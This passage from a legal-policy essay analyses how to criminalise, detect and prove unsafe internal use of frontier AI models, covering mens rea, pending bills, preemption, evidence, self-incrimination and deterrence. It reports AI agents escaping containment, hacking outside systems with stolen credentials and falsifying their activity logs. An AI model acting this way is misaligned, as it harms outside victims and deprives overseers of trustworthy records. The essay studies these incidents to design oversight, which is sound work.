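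| Engineer who forwards the alert | Could be guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Head of the pilot | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if she knew her conduct was unlawful |
| Chief executive who saw neither the score nor the alert | Guilty unless she was powerless to prevent it | Not guilty, unless she ignored other warnings | Not guilty |

Strict liability would convict people who were not responsible along with the person who was. The main obstacle to it is *Staples v. United States* (1994), in which a rifle's owner said he didn't know it was a machine gun. The statute did not specify a mental state, but the Court treated the possible ten-year sentence as a sign that Congress had intended to require one. Older public welfare offences had mostly carried fines or short jail terms. Congress can still impose strict liability if it does so explicitly, but if a statute carries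 a long prison sentence and doesn't mention a mental state, judges will probably require one.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It fits the direct ban because the typical wrong, as in the pilot, is that somebody sees the warning and carries on. Its drawback is that it gives the chief executive a reason to stay ignorant. American courts already treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, and requiring alerts above a certain level to go to a named executive would make it harder to stay ignorant.

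The Sanders–Casar bill also uses recklessness, but pairs it with far too heavy a sentence. According to Tom's Guide, "certain company decisionmakers" and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A closer comparison is involuntary manslaughter, which carries a federal maximum of eight years even though somebody has died. Twenty years seems excessive for an executive who misjudged whether a model exceeded human performance in "most domains", though not for one who deliberately built a machine she knew could overthrow the government. According to the September summary, the bill would also punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. An attempt ordinarily requires intent, so the bill would need separate provisions for intentional and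 reckless violations, with separate maximum sentences.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which according to Tom's Guide includes loss of authorisation to operate and forfeiture of intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. Forfeiture raises the question of what the government would do with the weights of a forbidden model once it owned them. For superintelligence, the sponsors propose that the new department supervise its destruction.

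In criminal law "wilfully" usually means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which statute it broke. In a direct ban this would excuse too many people, because a manager who sincerely thought her monitor was good enough did not know she was breaking the law. The word causes little trouble in a stop-order offence, because someone served the order on the company and the prosecutor can show who opened it. Ten years is also easier to justify for someone who refused a direct instruction to stop than for someone who misjudged the risk.

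Limiting the offence to "decisionmakers" is right, because it excludes the thousands of employees who use the model as instructed. But large companies spread decisions across committees. A statute can solve this by requiring the developer to designate one senior person for each model it uses outside containment, with the authority to shut it down. That person would be the natural defendant under all three clauses, and so would have a strong reason to read the alerts. The company should also be liable. Otherwise it could designate somebody junior, pay her legal fees and treat them as a research expense.

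### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these offences is close to becoming federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and lists no later step as of September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was also still in committee in early November, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The AEGIS Act is a company's draft and has no legal force.

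Another September proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary, so breaking them would not be an offence. A statute like the sample ban could still use them as its list of safeguards.

The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, including the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill of 2025. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress under a new number, but it starts over with new committees and possibly without some of its sponsors.

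### Whether a state could create the crime itself

A state legislature does not have to wait for Congress, but if the FRONTIER Act is revived and passes, section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets.

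A crime of running a model without safeguards is none of those three things. Section 9 also preserves states' power to regulate the "use or deployment" of AI systems by deployers and users, expressly including through criminal law, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". Internal use is not on that list, although the bill names it elsewhere, so a state could fairly conclude that Congress did not bar states from regulating it.

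The developer would answer that it is a developer whatever it is doing, and that agents that write training code are engaged in model development. This is unconvincing for a coding assistant that maintains the payroll program, but it is quite a good argument for automated research. A state crime is therefore most exposed to challenge when it covers automated research, the most worrying kind of internal use.

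Federal law would be more likely to preempt a state approval offence than a state ban. Under section 9, a rule about catastrophic risk counts as "verification" if it requires a developer to obtain outside approval as a condition of development, training, evaluation or release. A state could try to limit its approval rule to operation after development ends, but if a model never stops training, a court might find that its development never ends. State stop orders look safer. The clause that makes section 8 the exclusive route binds only federal officials, and a state judge who orders a company to disconnect its agents isn't asking for a report or an audit. A developer could still argue that separate orders from fifty states would obstruct the federal scheme, and courts sometimes accept such arguments even when the statute doesn't address the issue.

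A cautious state would therefore narrowly ban operating a dangerous model with outside connections and without working safeguards. It would leave out any duty to file, certify or disclose, and let a court order the use to stop. It would also have to stop requiring developers to file a trial plan to qualify for the defence, since a court could treat that as a disclosure duty, and let them keep the plan in their own records instead.

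## Detecting and proving use that nobody outside can see

To enforce an offence of unsafe internal use, the state first has to learn that the use is happening and then prove it to a jury. When a developer runs a model only on its own work, nearly all the evidence is on its own computers, and some of the witnesses are the people a prosecutor would want to charge. A public release is easier to prove because thousands of outsiders can testify to when it happened.

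*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and events in 2026 mostly bear this out.

| Source of evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | How it fails |
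|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | What the company concluded about a risk | The developer writes them and a state office keeps them | They omit the underlying data, and nobody has to check them |
| Incident reports | The date and outline of an accident | The developer | The thresholds are high, and a company reports only what it notices |
| Whistleblowers | Who knew what, and when | Individual employees | Few employees have specific protection |
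| Independent auditors | Whether the company followed its own rules | The auditor, within limits the developer sets | Visits are periodic, and auditors may be unable to copy records |
| Embedded evaluators | How models behave in daily work | The developer, which agrees the terms | The terms can exclude managers' decisions |
| Access and computing logs | Which account ran which model, when and with what permissions | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | People or agents can delete or alter them |
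| Victims | Damage to an outside system | The victim | They often can't tell whose agent it was, and they see nothing that stays in-house |

### What the official reports have produced

The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where developers submit their internal-use summaries and incident reports. The public can't find out what the summaries contain. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but not on the summaries.

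California's SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports and lets it send them to other state agencies, but neither provision covers developers' summaries. A summary describing a plainly unsafe use might therefore go unread, and an official who did read it would have no clear authority to pass it to a prosecutor. The attorney general could subpoena the developer's own copy, but only if he had a reason to ask.

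A summary would prove little about the use itself, even if a prosecutor obtained it. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing has nothing to send. A summary is more useful against a company that lied in it, because SB 53 makes it a civil violation to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The federal FRONTIER Act would require a similar quarterly summary. If the bill passed, a lie in that summary could lead to prison, because it is already a federal crime to knowingly and wilfully deceive a federal agency about a material fact. The bill's own ban on false statements covers only the reports that accompany a launch.

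Developers' published frameworks don't supply a clear line either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applied to agents used only in-house if they were "significant" and substantially advanced the capability frontier. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a safety review before large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Neither specified a number of users, agents or days. Both predate the 2026 incidents, and companies often revise such documents, but such wording gives a prosecutor the same difficulty as "extensively" in SB 53.

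Incident reporting under SB 53 failed its first serious test. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, a senior official of the emergency office said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. About two weeks later, outside investigators reported that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which bears on the clause most likely to apply, the one about deceptive models.

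At another hearing, on October 27, Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

The FRONTIER Act would lower the threshold for reporting. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it had occurred. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape. But the deadline still depends on what the company notices, so a company that never reviews old runs has less to report. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach in Australia nearly two months after it happened, and only because the team was reviewing old runs.

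SB 53's reporting form covers the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies for reporting and whether it involved internal use. It omits which model ran and who approved the run, the facts a prosecutor would most want to know.

### Employees, auditors and evaluators

An employee can explain things that rarely appear in logs, such as why a manager let a failing test continue. But as far as is publicly known, no employee exposed any of the 2026 break-ins by going to the authorities. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on whistleblower reports.

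SB 53's special protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A programmer on the billing team who notices escaped agents is not covered. Employees who are covered get fairly strong protection. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on its response to their concerns. If an employee shows that her report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's RAISE Act.

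A criminal offence would help here even if the legislature did not change these rules. California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a public body, and SB 53 preserves that protection. At present, an engineer who sees staff using an uncontained model may have no violation to report. Making that use a crime would give her one, which may be the offence's most useful effect on detection.

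California has also begun to create a profession of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills in 2026, one creating a framework for independent audits and the other a state registry of auditors with standards of independence. The sponsors' June announcement, EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, described the safety standards as voluntary. CBS News mentions no requirement that a frontier developer hire an auditor, so the state may have qualified auditors with no right to enter a developer's premises.

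The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to have a yearly audit, with access to the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs. But the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read everything on its premises. Without notes, an auditor would have trouble giving reliable evidence about what they saw if the case came to trial two years later.

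The bill has stricter rules for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years. These companies would need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, which must report at least every six months. The assessment expressly covers internal use, and the government could demand the unredacted report and supporting material, which would give it substantial evidence. However, the assessors mainly judge whether a company manages catastrophic risk well enough, so their papers may not record who opened a particular connection on a particular day.

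Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or longer and see more of its daily practice, but so far only by agreement with the company. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the company redacted much of the key evidence from the resulting assessment. At OpenAI, Mission Local reports, investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded, both of which a jury would need to know to decide whether a manager was reckless.

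The investigators had good reason to accept these terms, since otherwise they would have seen nothing. A confidentiality contract would not excuse them from a grand jury subpoena, so a prosecutor could still make them testify about what they saw. Developers know this, and some may respond by admitting fewer outsiders.

### Logs, victims and California's lawsuit

Access logs are the best evidence of internal use, because ordinary security practice already requires a company to record who used which system. If a developer rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider's records can also show how many chips it used and when, but usually not which model ran on them. These records are mainly useful for checking what the developer says. If a company claims to have shut down 30,000 agents but its chip use didn't fall, investigators have reason to question the claim.

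American courts generally admit machine-produced records once a witness shows that the system is reliable, because the hearsay rule applies to statements by people. After the July incident, a defence lawyer will ask, if agents could edit some logs, how the jury can trust the others. Keeping logs on a separate system that the agents can't write to would mostly answer this objection.

Victims have done more than any official channel to expose the use of unreleased models. Cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stressed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and the Australian government might never have noticed the Medicare breach. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports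 that OpenAI's agents also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Those interactions became public after the company reviewed its models' behaviour.

Once an incident is public, officials can demand documents. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes California's subpoena, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the whole industry, and a request for information from a coalition of 15 states. Bonta's office claims authority over internal work as well as products. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta says developers must prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service".

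On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

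If the suit succeeds, general civil law will cover some unsafe testing without a statute on frontier models. The case would still be a poor guide to detecting internal use. The investigation began because an outside company noticed a break-in and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. If the agents had only corrupted OpenAI's own research, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

### Which model, when, for what purpose and on whose authority

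Even after the state has discovered a use and seized the records, it still has to connect a particular model to a particular person. The exact models involved in the Hugging Face attack were still not public after months of publicity, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The prosecutor has to show which version of a model ran, because the developer may change it every day. If testers found a dangerous hacking ability on Monday and engineers retrained the model on Wednesday, the defence will say that nobody tested the version that ran on Thursday. A hash, which is a short code that software computes from the model's weights, can identify the version because any change to the weights produces a different code. If the company records the hash whenever it loads a model, an expert can check whether the version that ran was the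 one tested.

Matching the model in use to an earlier one that showed a listed capability doesn't help if the two versions differ. The statute could cover a model that has shown a listed capability "or derives from one that has", unless the developer has retested it and found the capability gone. Legislators should write this into the definition of the offence. Presuming that the later model was dangerous would be riskier, because the Constitution limits how far they can shift the burden of proof onto the accused.

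Dates matter because the accused may have learned of the danger only partway through, and because prosecutors have limited time to bring charges, usually five years for a federal crime. Some proposals would let developers discard the evidence before that time runs out. SB 1047, according to the California Legislature's summary, required a developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was commercially or publicly available, plus five years. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for audit reports, based on how long any of the developer's models is "deployed". The retention period never starts for a company that never releases a model. A rule meant for internal use should count the period from the last day the model ran.

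To establish purpose, a prosecutor need not rely on what the company called the activity. The instructions given to the agents show what they were supposed to do, and the company's code archive shows whether it kept the results. An agent whose code went into the payroll system was doing ordinary work, whatever the project was called. Purpose is harder to prove for research, because a genuine test can also produce useful results. The sample ban set out earlier mostly avoids this problem because it depends on connections and safeguards, and purpose matters only in the defence for a filed trial plan.

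Authority is the hardest to prove. A log may show that a manager's account granted internet access at 2 a.m., but agents can act through employees' accounts, and in July some used stolen credentials. The prosecutor therefore needs evidence from the manager herself, such as a message or a meeting note. In the invented pilot with 3,000 employees, the engineer's email would supply much of this evidence, because it shows when the head of the pilot learned that agents had used a stolen password. If the developer had to name one responsible person for each model, prosecutors would know who had the power to stop it, but not what that person knew.

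### Whether people can refuse to report

A legislature could solve many of these problems by requiring those in charge to report unsafe use. However, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing individuals, though not companies, to give testimony that could help convict them.

In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the records of two small companies from Randy Braswell, who ran and effectively owned both. He objected that handing over the records would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that he had to produce them because he held them on the companies' behalf. Prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell himself had produced the records, but jurors could infer from his position that he knew what was in them. An AI executive therefore can't withhold the company's logs by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination.

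An employee responsible for a company's records may be able to refuse to explain why some are missing. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a union officer who had failed to produce the union's books did not have to testify about where they were. A company is less able to refuse questions. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court said that a company must appoint someone who can answer on its behalf without incriminating himself.

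A duty on a named person to file a report is more vulnerable to a self-incrimination challenge. *Marchetti v. United States* (1968) concerned a federal law that made professional gamblers register and pay a special tax. Nearly every state punished gambling, and the tax authorities shared the register with prosecutors. The Supreme Court reversed Marchetti's conviction for failing to register and pay, because the law was aimed at a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities" and complying would have helped to convict him.

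Three years later, the Supreme Court limited that protection in *California v. Byers*. California required drivers to stop after an accident and leave their name and address, and the Court upheld the duty by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority reasoned that the law applied to all drivers, that most accidents involve no crime and that the information served mainly to settle claims for damages. Justice Harlan, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the risk of incrimination was real but the state's need for the information outweighed it.

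A rule that every frontier developer must report every escape resembles the rule in *Byers*, since running a model is usually lawful and an escape can happen without any crime. A rule that a manager must report that she is running a dangerous model without the required safeguards is much closer to *Marchetti*, because the report would amount to a confession. It would also apply to far fewer people than the rule in *Byers*, which covered California's drivers. A drafter can avoid most of the self-incrimination problem by placing the duty on the company and letting it choose who signs, but a named manager has more reason to report promptly if the duty is her own.

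### The bargain in the Clean Water Act

Under the Clean Water Act, the person in charge of a ship or facility must notify the government immediately on learning of an illegal spill of oil or a hazardous substance. Failing to do so carries up to five years in prison. In exchange, prosecutors may not use the notification against an individual in a criminal case, except one for perjury or making a false statement, but they may use it against the company.

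Until 1990 the protection also covered companies and barred evidence that investigators found by following up the notification. Congress removed both parts after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The protection does not apply to civil penalties. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government rely on an Oklahoma oil operator's own report of a leak to impose a $500 civil penalty.

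If a legislature copied the present rule for AI, prosecutors could not use a report as evidence against the manager who filed it. That could be a real loss, because a report is among the best evidence of what she knew and when. But prosecutors could still use the logs, the alerts and colleagues' messages. Suppose the head of the pilot had reported the stolen password on day 10 and left the agents running. A jury could not see her report, but it could see the email that prompted it. If she had stopped the agents promptly, she would have had a defence anyway.

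In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can override the privilege against self-incrimination only if it promises not to use the testimony or anything derived from it. If a court treated the AI report as testimony protected by the privilege, the present Clean Water Act rule would not be enough to compel it. Congress could restore the Act's broader pre-1990 protection, but prosecutors would then have to prove that their evidence came from a source other than the report, and a guilty manager might file early to taint the investigation. The narrower present rule, combined with a duty on the company to report, is a better starting point, because learning of a danger weeks earlier is worth losing one document as evidence.

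### The incentive to keep fewer records

If proving the offence depends on logs, developers have a reason to keep fewer of them. A company could delete its AI agents' records after a week and cite storage costs, or ask staff to discuss alerts by telephone. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), a case about Enron's auditor, the Supreme Court said that businesses commonly have retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government.

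Under existing law, anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal matter can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the matter has not formally begun. But a company that never made the record doesn't commit this crime. SB 53 imposes no general duty to keep logs. Under that law, developers only have to keep material they have redacted from a published document, and they must keep it for five years.

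The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years, but it may have no penalty for failing to do so. The penalty clause lists the subsections whose breach can cost $1 million a day. It omits subsection (l), on record-keeping, but includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on developers. This looks like a lettering mistake, similar to the one that once left ricin out of a federal crime.

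A separate record-keeping offence could be short:

> (1) A developer must keep a record of the following for five years after a frontier model last runs with live access to outside systems:
>
> (a) each version that ran, identified by a fingerprint of its weights, and the times at which it started and stopped;
>
> (b) each permission it received and the person who approved it; and
>
> (c) each required safeguard, and any period when it was not working.
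>
> (2) A person who knowingly falsifies or destroys the record, or prevents the developer from keeping it, commits an offence.

A company that merely kept bad records would pay a civil penalty. The clause doesn't require companies to keep the full text of what their agents wrote, because Anthropic's agents alone make more than a billion decisions a month, and storing it all would be expensive and attractive to thieves. The required records would still cover most of what a prosecutor has to prove about which version of the model was used, when, and on whose authority.

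The regulator should also list a tamper-resistant log among the safeguards that the main ban requires, so that a missing log would be part of the offence. Otherwise, a developer that deleted its logs would often be safer from conviction than one that kept them.

### Whether a fine would deter

A fine deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if

*pF* > *G*,

where *F* is the fine, *p* is the probability that the state detects and proves the violation, and *G* is what the company gains from it. A fine of $10 million with a 10 percent chance of detection has an expected cost of $1 million, so it deters only violations worth less than that.

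There is no published figure for the value of a day's internal use, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose a developer spends about $11 billion a year on research, or $30 million a day. If an unreleased model makes that work 10 percent more productive, each day of use is worth $3 million. The gain from breaking the law may be much smaller if the law only requires safeguards, because the developer then saves only what the safeguards would have cost. It may be larger if the model speeds up research dramatically. The table assumes 90 days of illegal use and three values for the daily gain.

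| Gain per day | Gain over 90 days | Number of SB 53 violations at $1 million each needed to match it, if detection is certain | Probability of detection needed with a penalty of $10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $27 million | 27 | 3% |
| $3 million | $270 million | 270 | 30% |
| $15 million | $1.35 billion | 1,350 | No probability is high enough |

SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation, and it does not count each day as a separate violation. Under the middle assumption, the maximum penalty for one violation equals the gain from eight hours of use. Even guaranteed detection wouldn't deter a company that expected to pay that penalty only once.

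The daily penalty works much better because it grows with the gain. The $10 million figure comes from the FRONTIER Act, which imposes that penalty only for breaching an emergency order. The last column therefore shows what would happen if a legislature applied it to the unsafe use itself.

Poor records weaken even a large daily penalty. If the state can prove only 30 of the 90 days from the logs, the maximum fine falls from $900 million to $300 million, and the probability of detection needed in the middle case rises from 30 percent to 90 percent. A company can therefore reduce its expected fine by deleting logs, even if it can't conceal the whole violation.

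California's suit shows how small existing penalties can be. Engadget reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents once, the total would be $200,000. If it also counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack as a violation, the penalty for that attack alone would be $1.75 million, less than a day's gain on the middle assumption. The order he wants, which would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, could cost OpenAI far more.

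These calculations leave out lost customers, legal costs and the chance that a scandal brings stricter laws. They also assume the company is a single decision-maker that estimates *p* correctly. But the gap between SB 53's cap and the likely gains is so wide that reasonable changes to the assumptions don't close it.

Prison changes the calculation because the decision-maker can't pass the sentence on to shareholders. Suppose a manager expects a $500,000 bonus for finishing a project on time, and would pay $10 million to avoid two years in prison. A 5 percent chance of that sentence would offset the bonus. The daily penalty, with the same 5 percent chance of detection, would not deter her company in the middle case. If she also owns shares that would gain $5 million, the chance of prison would have to be 55 percent to offset her total gain, so prison may deter salaried managers better than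 founders.

Convicting an individual is harder than fining a company. The prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the defendant knew, and the defendant can refuse to testify. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Raising the maximum sentence from two years to ten would therefore probably deter less unsafe use than a reliable log of model use or one more protected witness.

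The threat of prison helps prosecutors find witnesses. An engineer who faces a charge has a reason to testify against the manager who gave the order, and the state can offer her immunity to do so. But the same threat also gives everyone involved a stronger reason to keep quiet, so engineers who merely followed instructions should be able to report what they saw without risking prosecution.
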